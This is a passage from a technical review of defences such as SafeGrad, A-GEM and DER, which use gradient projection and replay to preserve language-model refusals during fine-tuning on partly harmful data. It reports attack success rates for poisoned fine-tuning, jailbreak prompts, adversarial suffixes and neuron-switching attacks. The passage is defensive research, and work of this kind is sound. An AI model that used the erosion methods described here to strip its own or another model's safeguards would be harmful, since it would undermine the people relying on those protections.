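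A cosine measured at the start of training would miss the conflict if curvature steers training into safety-sensitive directions only later, as Springer and colleagues argue. The steps could also be too large for the formula, or follow a different direction from the gradient, as they do with AdamW, which Yi and colleagues used. Finally, refusals could weaken without any rise in the safety loss if the safety set doesn't represent the requests that the model starts to answer.

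### Why the sign is hard to measure

Other researchers report conflict on ordinary tasks. In *NeuronGuard*, a defence against jailbreaks and neuron tampering, Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) found negative inner products between safety and task gradients in a large fraction of steps when they trained a Llama model on film-review sentiment. The paper on SPF, another projection defence, also reports a negative correlation between the two gradients. Random variation between batches and the choice of safety loss could explain much of the difference between these findings and the clean cosine of 0.02.

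At each step, the provider estimates the task and safety gradients from small random batches. Yi and colleagues use batches of 10 examples. Suppose the true inner product of the two gradients is 1, and the estimates are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5. Then 42% of steps will appear to conflict even though the full gradients agree. If the true value is −1, a rule that projects only on conflict will miss the conflict in 42% of steps. Many steps can therefore appear to conflict even when the average inner product is close to zero, so a count of conflicting steps doesn't show whether the task harms safety overall.

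Noise also makes the measured cosine closer to zero than the true one. If the two batches are independent, noise leaves the average inner product unchanged but makes both gradient estimates longer. If it doubles both lengths, a true cosine of −0.4 will measure about −0.1. Some of the small cosines in the literature may therefore come from stronger conflicts measured with small batches.

The safety loss matters even more, because it defines what counts as a conflict. The simplest choice is the loss on the refusals in the safety set. If those refusals are worded differently from the model's own, part of the safety gradient only changes wording, and the task gradient can conflict with that part without making the model more willing to help with something dangerous.

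SafeGrad's preferred loss instead compares the current model with the original one. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, on the answers to safety prompts. At the starting weights the two models are identical, so this loss is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is zero. The sign test has nothing to work with on the first step. After a small weight change Δ, the gradient of the loss is approximately FΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix, which describes how strongly small moves in each weight direction change the model's output distribution (here, on the safety prompts). If the task gradient g has stayed roughly constant for k steps, then Δ = −ηkg, and its inner product with the safety gradient is

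⟨g, FΔ⟩ = −ηk gᵀFg

Because gᵀFg is never negative, a steady task gradient will conflict with the KL loss as soon as it has changed the answers to safety prompts, even if it has made the refusals firmer. The KL loss is therefore good at preventing any change in behaviour on the safety set, but a poor test of whether a task is pushing the model towards compliance. This is also a reason to suspect that the clean cosine of 0.02 came from the ordinary refusal loss.

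Gao and colleagues use a third kind of safety loss, which includes a term that trains the model to refuse while its most safety-relevant neurons are switched off. Ordinary safety training doesn't teach this, so some of the conflict they observed may be between the task and this new skill rather than between the task and the refusals the model already had.

### Conflict in single training examples

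If gradient conflict causes the damage, training on examples with little conflict should be fairly safe. Guo and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and two versions of it with extra safety training. They ranked Alpaca examples by how closely each example's gradient matched a gradient from harmful training data, then trained all the weights on the 100 that matched least.

| Model | Before | 100 random examples | 100 least conflicting examples |
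|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 6.2% | 76.2% | 52.7% |
| With 256 extra safety examples | 0% | 83.0% | 54.2% |
| With 10,000 extra safety examples | 0% | 63.4% | 54.6% |

Choosing the least conflicting examples prevented between 14% and 35% of the rise in attack success. A second ranking method helped less, with attack success rates from 62% to 71%, and on the third model it did worse than random selection. Guo and colleagues conclude that gradient conflict affects how severe the damage is, but that damage can occur without it.

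This is good evidence against picking safe data by its initial gradients, but weaker evidence against projection. The examples were ranked before training by their similarity to harmful data, not by a safety loss, so an example could rank low and still have a negative inner product with the safety gradient. Conflict may also have developed as the weights changed, and a method that recomputes the safety gradient at every step could respond to it. But the run took only 25 steps. If refusals collapsed that fast because the steps were too large for the first-order formula to hold, projection would not have prevented the collapse.

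Filtering much larger datasets also helps somewhat. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) computed compressed gradients for all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset. They removed the 20% whose gradients best matched those of 43,469 unsafe responses, and trained three small models on the rest. They then attacked each model by adding an optimised string of tokens to harmful requests. The attack success rate fell from 47.7% to 37% for Qwen, from 38% to 30% for Llama and from 48% to 41% for Olmo. When a judge model that read the text chose which 20% to remove, Qwen's rate barely changed, at 47.3%.

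Gradients can reveal harm that isn't visible in the text. Most of the attack's success remained after filtering, but some of it would probably have occurred anyway, since the attack is designed to break safety-trained models too. Reddy and colleagues also found that the filter more often removed simple coding tasks and arithmetic word problems. They suggest that direct answers may reinforce a general habit of immediate compliance, but stress that they haven't established this as the cause.

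In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) looked at the length of each example's gradient instead of its direction. They made three selections of 3,000 examples from the 15,000 harmless instructions in the Dolly dataset, taking those with the longest gradients, those with gradients closest to the median length, and a random sample. They then trained two models on each selection.

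| Training examples | Attack success rate, Qwen-2.5-7B | Attack success rate, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Median gradients | 5.8% | 4.9% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Longest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |

The pattern held under LoRA training on four datasets in a row, covering general instructions, maths, medicine and reading comprehension. Averaged over the four stages, selecting examples near the median cut the attack success rate from 36.7% to 10.2% for Qwen-2.5 and from 44.2% to 18.3% for Llama. Training on a random fifth of the data gave rates of 31.1% and 31.9%, so using less data explains only part of the benefit. Training on the examples with the shortest gradients was safer still, but task performance was 0.8 to 1.9 points lower than with the median ones.

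The examples with long gradients weren't especially suspicious. In a sample of 10,000, their answers averaged 11.5 tokens, against 54.6 for the median group, and many were classification tasks or questions with short factual answers. Bach and colleagues think the gradients are long because the model tends towards wordier answers. They also suggest that training on these examples moves the model back towards its state before safety training, but their evidence for this is thin. They compared the gradients with the direction from the safety-trained weights back to the original pretrained ones, and over the whole model the cosines were only about 0.006. In the most affected parts of the last layer, restricted to the 1,000 weights that safety training had changed most, the cosine was 0.119 for long gradients and 0.104 for median ones in a Qwen model, and 0.104 and 0.102 in Llama.

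The difference in length is much larger, with long gradients averaging 16.8, over four times the median group's 3.9. At the same negative cosine, a gradient four times as long raises the safety loss four times as fast under plain gradient descent, and it has more influence on the average direction of its batch. A few examples could therefore cause most of the damage to safety without noticeably changing the average cosine.

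Two things complicate that explanation. When Bach and colleagues limited the size of each update's gradient, the attack success rate for Qwen-2.5 fell only to 31.2%. They take this as evidence that particular examples cause the harm, not just large gradients. But AdamW rescales its updates, so the limit probably had less effect than it would with plain gradient descent. The judge, Llama Guard 3, may also have exaggerated the harm from the largest gradients. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that one-character answers set off false alarms in Llama Guard, and a model trained on very short answers might give more of them.

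### Conflict in particular attention heads

Conflict may also be concentrated in parts of the network. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines conflict in attention heads, the units in each layer that determine which earlier tokens influence the current one. The paper studies the opposite problem, in which safety training damages general ability, but the inner product of the two gradients is the same in both directions. To first order, if a safety step in some head raises the loss on general questions, a step on those questions in the same head raises the safety loss.

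Conflict-Aware Sparse Tuning (CAST) gives each attention head a score before safety training starts. One factor in the score is (1 − cosine)/2, where the cosine compares the head's gradients on 500 harmful prompts with its gradients on 500 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. This factor is 0.5 for orthogonal gradients and higher for conflicting ones. The other factor compares how much the model's accuracy and its refusals change when the head is switched off. A head scores highly if its gradients conflict and general ability depends on it more than safety does.

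Cai and colleagues then sorted the heads into four equal groups by score and did safety training on one group at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, training the highest-scoring quarter cut average general accuracy from 66.1% to 56%, while training the lowest-scoring quarter cut it to 61.3%, with about the same gain in safety. In Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy fell from 76.9% to 54.8% with the highest-scoring heads and to 73.3% with the lowest. Most of the high-scoring heads were in the middle and later layers. The experiments covered only one of the weight matrices in each head and no layers outside attention.

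Gradient direction alone predicted the damage much less well than the full score. When Cai and colleagues sorted Llama's heads by direction only, the four groups had average cosines of about −0.26, −0.04, 0.10 and 0.34. Their mean is close to zero, although a quarter of the heads conflict quite strongly. Training the most conflicting group lowered general accuracy by 8.8 points, and training the least conflicting group still lowered it by 5.6. Across the four groups, conflict had a correlation of −0.13 with the MMLU accuracy lost per point of safety gained, compared with 0.99 for the full score. Four data points are too few to rely on the exact correlations, but the accuracy figures agree with Guo and colleagues' finding that reducing the initial conflict reduces the damage without preventing it.

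Cai and colleagues also tried correcting conflict during training. When they trained all the heads in Llama, average general accuracy fell to 36.8% without correction but only to 59.7% with PCGrad. The safety score was almost the same (90.6% without PCGrad and 89.8% with it). This is better evidence for the first premise than a correlation, because PCGrad acts on conflict as it arises. However, projection may not explain all of the benefit. In Mistral-7B, MMLU accuracy rose from 47% before safety training to 53.1% after safety training with PCGrad. Removing conflict alone would be unlikely to improve on the original model, so the gradient from the MMLU questions was probably training the model as well as correcting the safety updates.

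## Removing the conflicting part of each update

SafeGrad is a direct application of gradient surgery to fine-tuning. At each step, if the task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient, it removes the component of the task gradient that lies along the safety gradient. It then adds the safety gradient to the update. Adding that gradient is itself a form of safety training, so SafeGrad's results, like those of Cai and colleagues' experiment with PCGrad, leave open how much of the benefit comes from projection.

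### How SafeGrad makes an update

Each update takes four steps:

1. Draw a batch of the customer's examples and compute the task gradient g.
2. Draw a batch of safety examples and compute the safety gradient s.
3. If ⟨g, s⟩ is negative, compute g̃ = g − (⟨g, s⟩ / ‖s‖²) s. Otherwise let g̃ = g.
4. Pass g̃ + ρs to the optimiser. The constant ρ sets the weight of the safety gradient and is 1 by default.

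A-GEM uses the same projection but leaves out the fourth step, so its update is just g̃.

In the earlier example, the task gradient is (4, −2) and the safety gradient is (1, 3). Projecting the task gradient gives (4.2, −1.4), and adding the safety gradient gives (5.2, 1.6). To first order, this update lowers the safety loss by 10η and the task loss by 17.6η. Adding the safety gradient without projecting first would give (5, 1), which lowers the two losses by 8η and 18η. An ordinary task step raises the safety loss by 2η. Projection removes that increase, and the added gradient then lowers the safety loss by 10η, so most of the safety improvement in this example comes from the added gradient.

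Yi and colleagues compute the safety gradient from a KL loss. For each safety prompt, this loss compares the probabilities that the original model gives to possible next tokens with those of the model in training:

KL = Σ p_original × ln(p_original / p_current)

where the sum runs over all tokens. Suppose the original model starts its answer with "Sorry" 90% of the time and "Sure" 10% of the time, and fine-tuning changes this to 60% and 40%. The loss is then 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. An ordinary refusal loss looks only at the probability of the tokens in one stored refusal. The KL loss uses the whole distribution, which gives the model more information per example. It also ties the model to the original's mistakes, because if the original answers a harmful prompt in the safety set, the KL loss pulls the model towards answering it too.

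### Results as the harmful ratio rises

Yi and colleagues tested SafeGrad on Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each run trained a LoRA adapter for 1,000 steps on 1,000 customer examples, with 100 safety examples for the defences that needed them. The comparison included four other defences:

- SafeInstr mixes the safety examples into the customer's data.
- Lisa alternates between training on the safety set and on the customer's data, and penalises large moves away from the previous phase's weights.
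- BESA trains the model to refuse harmful requests when a secret trigger is present, and the provider then adds the trigger to every prompt.
- PTST fine-tunes without a safety system prompt and restores that prompt when customers use the model.

The harmful scores for Gemma on film-review sentiment were:

| Method | 5% harmful | 10% | 15% | 20% | 25% | Mean | Mean task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
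| Plain fine-tuning | 34.9% | 51.0% | 53.0% | 54.1% | 53.8% | 49.36% | 94.29% |
| Lisa | 13.1% | 26.8% | 36.5% | 43.3% | 44.5% | 32.84% | 94.08% |
| SafeInstr | 3.1% | 16.7% | 24.2% | 32.7% | 37.5% | 22.84% | 94.22% |
| BESA | 5.0% | 11.1% | 17.0% | 20.2% | 22.5% | 15.16% | 93.58% |
| PTST | 3.7% | 7.3% | 13.6% | 14.2% | 19.7% | 11.70% | 93.39% |
| SafeGrad | 3.3% | 3.9% | 4.3% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.02% | 93.71% |

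At a harmful ratio of 5%, SafeInstr and PTST do about as well as SafeGrad. They fall behind as the ratio rises, while SafeGrad's harmful score hardly changes. The advantage also holds on other tasks and models. With Gemma, SafeGrad's mean harmful score was 3.86% on news classification and 3.8% on maths. On film reviews, it was 2.92% with Llama and 5.78% with Qwen. SafeGrad's average accuracy on maths was 66.2%, compared with 60% for plain fine-tuning.

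The safety examples, the harmful training examples and the test prompts all came from versions of BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful prompts and answers. The safety gradient would therefore probably be less useful against an unfamiliar kind of harmful data.

Yi and colleagues multiplied GPU memory by running time and found that SafeGrad used 27.71 gigabyte-hours, compared with 7.32 for plain fine-tuning. Replacing the KL loss with an ordinary refusal loss cut this to 14.43 but raised the harmful score from 4.4% to 11.7% at a 20% harmful ratio. Most of the difference in gigabyte-hours comes from running the original model at every step. Since neither that model nor the safety set changes, a provider could compute the model's probabilities on the safety set once and store them.

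### A less favourable test

Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, tested SafeGrad as a competitor to their own method and found a smaller benefit. They first gave each model extra safety training, then fine-tuned it for 20 passes through 1,000 examples, twice as many passes as in the original experiments. Their judge is also much stricter. It flagged 35% of the safety-trained Qwen-3.5-4B's answers even before task fine-tuning, so the change from that level matters more than the absolute score.

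On film reviews, the harmful score rose from 37.7% to 44.5% with SafeGrad and from 42.5% to 54.6% with plain fine-tuning as the harmful ratio went from 5% to 50%. At a ratio of 50%, SafeGrad prevented about half of the increase over the starting level of 35%. It also prevented about half of the increase for Qwen-3.5-9B and nearly two thirds for Llama-3.1-8B.

The longer training and the choice of safety data may each explain some of the difference from the original results. Entesari and Fazlyab used BeaverTails answers labelled safe, which are not necessarily refusals. Their results at least show that SafeGrad's harmful score doesn't stay nearly constant in every setup.

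Accuracy on film reviews is weak evidence that a defence still lets the model learn new tasks, because Qwen-3.5-4B already scored 91.5% on that task before fine-tuning. On maths, where the model had much more to learn, accuracy was 54.2% with SafeGrad and 63.3% with plain fine-tuning when half the fine-tuning data was harmful.

### Projection alone and replay alone

Alssum and colleagues tested projection and safety training separately. They adapted A-GEM to fine-tuning, with a memory of safety examples, and compared it with Dark Experience Replay (DER), which doesn't use projection. DER stores each safety example with the original model's logits, the raw token scores that the model turns into probabilities. During fine-tuning, it adds a penalty equal to the squared difference between the current and stored logits. Like the KL loss, this penalty pulls the model's answers to safety prompts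 back towards the original's.

The attack success rates for Llama 2 were:

| Method | Projects? | Trains on safety data? | Maths, clean | Maths, 10% harmful | Film reviews, 10% harmful | Code, 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | No | No | 66.0% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 86.9% |
| A-GEM | Yes | Only through the projection | 0.9% | 16.6% | 15.0% | 6.8% |
| SafeInstr | No | Yes, on refusals | Not tested | 5.8% | 6.4% | 7.2% |
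| DER | No | Yes, on logits | 0.5% | 2.3% | 5.9% | 1.7% |

The result on clean maths data is good evidence for the first premise. A-GEM changes an update only when the task gradient conflicts with the safety gradient. Without conflicts, it would be identical to plain fine-tuning, and the attack success rate would have been about 66%. So the gradient from harmless maths data must conflict with the safety gradient in at least some batches, even though Yi and colleagues found a slightly positive cosine on clean data.

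However, some of A-GEM's benefit could come from random conflicts. When it corrects an update, it always adds a positive multiple of the safety gradient. Even if the gradients of two small batches appear to conflict only because of noise, the correction still trains the model slightly on the safety examples.

With 10% harmful data, A-GEM does much better than plain fine-tuning but worse than DER on all three tasks. On maths and film reviews, it also does worse than SafeInstr, which just mixes in safety examples. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to harmful data directly contradicting safety training, a conflict they say gradient projection handles badly.

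A more specific explanation is that A-GEM does not reliably reverse damage. Its projection is meant to keep the safety loss from rising, but noisy gradients and finite step sizes still allow some increases. These accumulate unless a later task batch lowers the safety loss. DER's penalty grows as the model's answers move away from the original model's, so it corrects more strongly as the damage increases. Even with 30% harmful data, DER kept the attack success rate on maths to 4.8%.

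DER can make a model refuse more harmless prompts, an effect that neither the attack success rate nor task accuracy measures. After fine-tuning on maths with 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that superficially resemble dangerous ones, compared with 1.3% after plain fine-tuning. SafeGrad's low harmful score may come with a similar increase in refusals, since it also trains on harmful prompts at every step, but Yi and colleagues didn't measure this.

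In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) separately tested two kinds of safety training that replay can provide. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on three harmless tasks in a row, without projection, and mixed in 500 stored examples. In some runs, the model was trained to reproduce the stored answers, which were refusals to harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. In other runs, it was trained only to match the original model's logits on the same examples.

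| Training on the stored examples | Llama: attack success | Llama: harmless prompts refused | Mistral: attack success | Mistral: harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, before fine-tuning | 5.8% | 4.8% | 52.1% | 4.8% |
| None | 38.3% | 3.5% | 69.6% | 2.8% |
| Stored answers | 1.2% | 24.9% | 1.0% | 28.0% |
| Original logits | 4.9% | 4.5% | 46.7% | 7.9% |
| Both | 1.4% | 10.5% | 7.1% | 17.3% |

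For Llama, matching the original logits without any projection kept both harmful answers and unnecessary refusals close to their original levels, so a penalty of this kind can be enough by itself on harmless data. Mistral complied with about half of the harmful requests before fine-tuning, and the same penalty preserved that behavior. SafeGrad's KL loss would have the same problem with an original model that was already unsafe.

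The penalty doesn't always work. When Bach and colleagues added a KL penalty without projection while training on several harmless datasets in a row, the average attack success rate fell only from 36.7% to 33.5% for Qwen-2.5 and from 44.2% to 43.6% for Llama-3.1.

The choice of prompts for the penalty may matter. Learning without Forgetting, another method in the comparison by Alssum and colleagues, pulls the model's internal representations towards the original's on the customer's own data instead of on safety prompts. It kept attack success on maths at 2.7% with 10% harmful data, but at 20% the rate rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER, which uses safety prompts. The two methods also match different quantities, so the prompts may not explain the whole gap.

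### How much the projection adds to SafeGrad

When the gradients conflict, we can rewrite SafeGrad's update as

g̃ + ρs = g + (ρ + |⟨g, s⟩| / ‖s‖²) s

So projection has the same effect as giving the safety gradient more weight for that step. In the two-weight example, it raises the safety gradient's weight from 1 to 1.2. In general, the extra weight is the absolute value of the cosine between the two gradients multiplied by ‖g‖/‖s‖, the length of the task gradient relative to the safety gradient.

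Even at a cosine of −0.16, which Yi and colleagues measured on purely harmful data, the projected task gradient keeps over 97% of its squared length. Projection removes the part that raises the safety loss, so this figure doesn't measure how much harm remains. But most of what the harmful examples contribute to the gradient is still there, and projection won't block any way of becoming more compliant that the safety gradient misses.

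If the task and safety gradients are equally long and their cosine is −0.16, projection raises the weight on safety only from 1 to 1.16, which is unlikely to matter much. If the task gradient is 20 times as long, projection adds 3.2 to the weight, so it provides most of the safety training. Large ratios are plausible with the KL loss, whose gradient is short while the model is still close to the original. Yi and colleagues don't report gradient lengths, so we can't calculate the extra weight in their experiments.

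A model with a single parameter shows why the extra weight could matter. Let x be the distance the parameter has moved from its original value. Suppose the KL loss is 5x², so its gradient is 10x, and harmful data give a constant task gradient of −2, which pushes x upwards. The learning rate is 0.01 and ρ is 1.

Without projection, x rises until the two gradients cancel at 10x = 2, so it settles at 0.2, where the KL loss is 0.2. With projection, the first step moves x to 0.02. From then on the gradients conflict, and because there is only one direction, projection removes the whole task gradient. The added safety gradient then moves x back towards zero. The KL loss never exceeds 0.002, a hundredth of its level without projection.

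Doubling the pull of the harmful data quadruples the KL loss in both cases, but the loss starts much lower with projection. This may be why SafeGrad's harmful score stays low at ratios where SafeInstr and Lisa fail. A real model can move in many more directions, and each batch gives only a rough estimate of the safety gradient, so projection will be a less effective barrier than in this example. Increasing ρ can have much the same effect as projection. With ρ = 10 and no projection, x would settle at 0.02.

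Yi and colleagues don't report a run with the KL loss at the same ρ but without projection, which would be the obvious way to measure projection's contribution. They also don't report a run with ρ = 0, which would show what projection achieves without the added gradient. The closest comparison in their paper is between SafeGrad with an ordinary refusal loss and SafeInstr, which had harmful scores of 11.7% and 32.7% respectively at a 20% harmful ratio.

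SafeGrad and SafeInstr differ in more than the projection. SafeInstr mixes 100 safety examples with 1,000 customer examples, so on average the safety gradient gets a tenth of the weight of the task gradient. SafeGrad gives the two gradients equal weight before any projection. This tenfold difference in relative weight might explain the whole gap in harmful scores.

Changing ρ gives some indirect evidence that projection helps. Lowering ρ from 1 to 0.5 raised SafeGrad's harmful score only from 3.9% to 4.4%. In the one-weight model without projection, the same change would double the distance from the original. The small effect suggests that the added gradient isn't the only thing keeping the model close to the original. But the harmful score might also have stayed low if the model had moved further without losing its refusals. Raising ρ as high as 100 lowered the score to about 3.4% but also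 reduced task accuracy by roughly one percentage point.

*Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum et al.) provides the best evidence that projection may be unnecessary. DER, which doesn't use projection, kept attack success on film reviews to 5.9% with 10% harmful data, similar to SafeGrad's harmful score of 3.9%. The two experiments used different models, test prompts and amounts of safety data, so the small difference between those figures is weak evidence of which method is better.

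Reducing gradient conflict doesn't guarantee a safer model. *Safety-Aligned Weights Are Not Enough* (2025) tests a defence that uses a teacher model, trained to refuse harmful prompts, to guide the fine-tuned model's answers and to filter harmful prompts from the customer's data. Guidance alone reduced gradient conflict but didn't improve safety while harmful prompts remained in the data. Filtering alone made the model less harmful but lowered task accuracy.

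Entesari and Fazlyab combine projection with a different way of reversing damage. They measure how much the loss on each safety example has risen since fine-tuning began, counting examples that improved as zero, and limit the average rise (to 0.005 in their settings). At each step they make the smallest change to the task update that keeps the model within the limit, to first order. If the model is well within the limit, they leave the task update unchanged, even if it conflicts with the safety gradient. If the model is over the limit, the correction goes beyond projection and lowers the loss again.

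On film reviews, their method gave Qwen-3.5-4B a harmful score between 31.1% and 34% at every harmful ratio from 5% to 50%, slightly below the 35% it started with. On maths, with a harmful ratio of 50%, the harmful score was 36%, compared with 49.5% for SafeGrad. But the model's maths accuracy reached only 26.7%, about half of SafeGrad's 54.2%. A strict limit on the safety loss may block much of what the model needs to learn, or the settings may have been too cautious for this task.

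### NeuronGuard's random choice

Like SafeGrad, NeuronGuard adds a safety gradient to the task gradient. When the two conflict, SafeGrad always corrects the task gradient, whereas NeuronGuard picks one of them at random and removes the part that conflicts with the other before adding the two. Gao and colleagues designed this rule to avoid systematically favouring either safety or the task.

In the two-weight example, correcting the task gradient gives SafeGrad's update of (5.2, 1.6). If we correct the safety gradient instead, it changes from (1, 3) to (1.4, 2.8), and the update becomes (5.4, 0.8). This update lowers the task loss by 20η, as much as an ordinary task step, but lowers the safety loss by 7.8η, compared with 10η for SafeGrad's update.

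Choosing at random which gradient to correct loses SafeGrad's first-order guarantee for safety. Suppose the task gradient is ten times as long, at (40, −20). If the rule corrects the task gradient, the update is (43, −11) and the safety loss still falls by 10η. If it corrects the safety gradient, the update is (41.4, −17.2) and the safety loss rises by 10.2η, slightly more than the 10η rise from adding the two gradients uncorrected. The projection therefore gives no protection on about half of the conflicting steps, so a provider who cares mainly about refusals has little reason to choose at random.

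Gao and colleagues tested their method without projection. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on harmless film reviews, then attacked the model with five kinds of jailbreak prompt and with NeuroStrike, which switches off neurons involved in refusals.

| How the gradients were combined | Attack success, jailbreak prompts | Attack success, NeuroStrike | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added without projection | 10% to 15% | 80% | 59% |
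| Both corrected | 6% to 17% | 22% | 66% |
| One corrected at random | 0% to 1% | 4% | 92% |

The very large benefit from projection that these results appear to show is hard to explain. Averaged over the random choice, NeuronGuard's update lies exactly halfway between the updates of the other two rules. In the two-weight example, adding without projection gives (5, 1), correcting both gives (5.6, 1.4), and the random rule averages (5.3, 1.2). It would be strange if the random rule reached 92% accuracy while both alternatives stayed below 70%, close to the 50% expected from guessing on a two-way task.

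The randomness itself might help, or the runs may have differed in some other way. Safety training without projection doesn't usually cause a collapse like this; Alssum and colleagues measured 94% accuracy on the same task with DER. Training the model to refuse with some of its neurons switched off, as NeuronGuard does, may also interfere with the task more than ordinary safety training does. The results are therefore weak evidence about SafeGrad, even though they come from a direct test of projection.

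### The first step

The gradient of SafeGrad's KL loss is zero at the original weights. SafeGrad therefore detects no conflict on the first step, has no safety gradient to add, and takes an ordinary fine-tuning step, even if every example in the first batch is harmful.

A single plain gradient step does very little damage at a small learning rate. The KL loss after the step is about ½η²gᵀFg, where η is the learning rate, g is the gradient and F is the Fisher matrix, so halving the learning rate cuts the damage to a quarter. In the one-weight model, the unprotected first step moved x only to 0.02.

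The second step can project, but only against changes that show up on its own batch of safety prompts. If the first step made the model more willing to help with fraud and the second batch contains only questions about weapons, the safety gradient may hardly reflect the change. The KL loss can reveal a dangerous direction only after the model has started to move in it.

The gradient of an ordinary refusal loss is usually nonzero from the start, so it can reveal conflict on the first step. But its direction may be unreliable when the model already refuses confidently. Projection ignores the safety gradient's length, so a poor estimate from a nearly perfect refusal affects the task update as much as a good one.

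### What AdamW does to a projected gradient

Yi and colleagues project the gradient before passing it to AdamW, whose rescaling can bring back the conflict. Suppose AdamW multiplies the second coordinate by 4 relative to the first. The projected gradient (4.2, −1.4) then becomes (4.2, −5.6), and its inner product with the safety gradient (1, 3) is −12.6, compared with −2 before projection.

Projection still helps in this example. Without it, AdamW would have turned the task gradient (4, −2) into (4, −8), whose inner product with the safety gradient is −20. But projection no longer guarantees that the safety loss won't rise, even for very small steps. Yi and colleagues plot the cosine between the two gradients after projection, and it stays at zero. This confirms that the subtraction works, but it doesn't measure the direction in which AdamW then moves the weights.

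AdamW also averages each new gradient with earlier ones, and its usual settings give the newest gradient only a tenth of the weight. SafeGrad removed from each earlier gradient the part that conflicted with the safety gradient at that step. If the safety gradient has since changed direction, the average can conflict with the current safety gradient.

The added safety gradient is less vulnerable to rescaling. AdamW multiplies every coordinate by a positive number, so the rescaled safety gradient always has a positive inner product with the original one. In the example, (1, 3) becomes (1, 12), and the inner product is 37. SafeGrad's full update, (5.2, 1.6), becomes (5.2, 6.4). Its inner product with the original safety gradient is 24.4, so it still lowers the safety loss. A-GEM has no added gradient to offset the conflict that rescaling brings back. If Alssum and colleagues trained with Adam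 or AdamW, as is usual with LoRA, this could be one reason A-GEM did so much worse than DER on poisoned data.

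## Protecting several safety directions at once

SafeGrad and A-GEM compare the task gradient with one safety gradient, averaged over a batch of safety examples, so they can miss a conflict that involves only one kind of dangerous request.

Safety may also involve more than one direction. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, cite research on models' internal activations that found a dominant direction for refusal and other directions, orthogonal to it, for further safety-related features. If the weights have a similar structure, a defence has to keep updates out of a whole subspace.

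### Building a subspace and removing it

Suppose a provider computes several safety gradients, perhaps one for each category of dangerous request, and writes them as the columns of a matrix S. As GPM does with layer inputs, the provider computes the singular value decomposition of S and keeps the k strongest directions, scaled to length one, as the columns of a matrix V. It then changes every task gradient g to

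g̃ = (I − VVᵀ)g

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Vᵀg lists the task gradient's components along the k directions, and multiplying that list by V turns it back into a vector to subtract. VVᵀ itself would be far too large to store for a model with billions of weights, but computing Vᵀg first takes only k inner products.

A model with three weights might have a safety gradient of (1, 3, 0) for requests about weapons, a safety gradient of (3, 1, 0) for requests about fraud, and a task gradient of (4, −2, 5). The singular value decomposition of the two safety gradients gives the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, with singular values of 4 and 2. Removing the task gradient's components along both directions leaves (0, 0, 5). To first order, a gradient descent step with learning rate η then changes neither safety loss and lowers the task loss by 25η, compared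 with 45η without the projection.

Keeping too few directions can be worse than keeping none. The direction (1, 1, 0) accounts for 80% of the squared length of the safety gradients, so a provider might keep only that one. Removing it alone gives (3, −3, 5). The average safety loss stays constant, but the loss on weapons requests rises by 6η, compared with 2η for the ordinary task step. This happens because the projection removes the part of the update that helped both kinds of refusal and leaves the part that improves one while weakening the other.

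Removing the whole subspace is safe but keeps only 56% of the task progress. GEM, which acts only when gradients conflict, would change the task gradient to (4.2, −1.4, 5) and keep 99%. It keeps more because the ordinary task step already lowers the loss on the fraud requests, and GEM doesn't remove that benefit.

A test for conflict is harder to define for a subspace than for one gradient, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary. A step against (1, 1, 0) lowers both safety losses and a step along it raises both, so a rule can keep the helpful steps and remove the harmful ones. A step in either direction along (1, −1, 0) helps one kind of refusal and harms the other. Removing only the (1, −1, 0) component gives (1, 1, 5), and the resulting update lowers both safety losses by 4η and the task loss by 27η.

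*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does the reverse, using a subspace to protect general ability during safety training. Its method, OGPSA, uses several small datasets, each covering one ability such as reasoning, coding or truthfulness. Every K steps, it computes one gradient per dataset, makes the gradients orthogonal to one another as OGD does, and drops any that adds almost no new direction. It then removes the part of each safety gradient that lies in the subspace spanned by the remaining gradients.

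Because each dataset contributes its own direction, a gain in truthfulness cannot offset a loss in coding under OGPSA, at least to first order. Sun and colleagues tested the method with supervised safety training followed by direct preference optimization. The average performance gain across their safety and general benchmarks rose from 34% to 42.7% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 19.7% to 33% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A provider could build a safety subspace in the same way, with one dataset for each category of dangerous request.

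### SPF and the low rank of safety gradients

Safety-preserving fine-tuning, or SPF, removes the components of each task gradient that conflict with a low-rank safety subspace. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, base it on three findings about safety-trained models:

- Safety gradients lie in a low-rank subspace, while task gradients spread over many more dimensions.
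- The two subspaces are often negatively correlated, so task updates and safety updates pull in conflicting directions.
- A single safety example is enough to estimate the dominant safety direction.

*Safety at One Shot*, a companion paper from largely the same group, reports measurements supporting the low-rank finding. The gradient for a weight matrix is a matrix of the same shape, and singular value decomposition splits it into pieces of the form σuvᵀ. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, the 10 largest pieces account for 75% of the safety gradient's squared length, the 20 largest for 86% and the 100 largest for 95%. In the Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models, the 20 largest account for between 92% and 95%.

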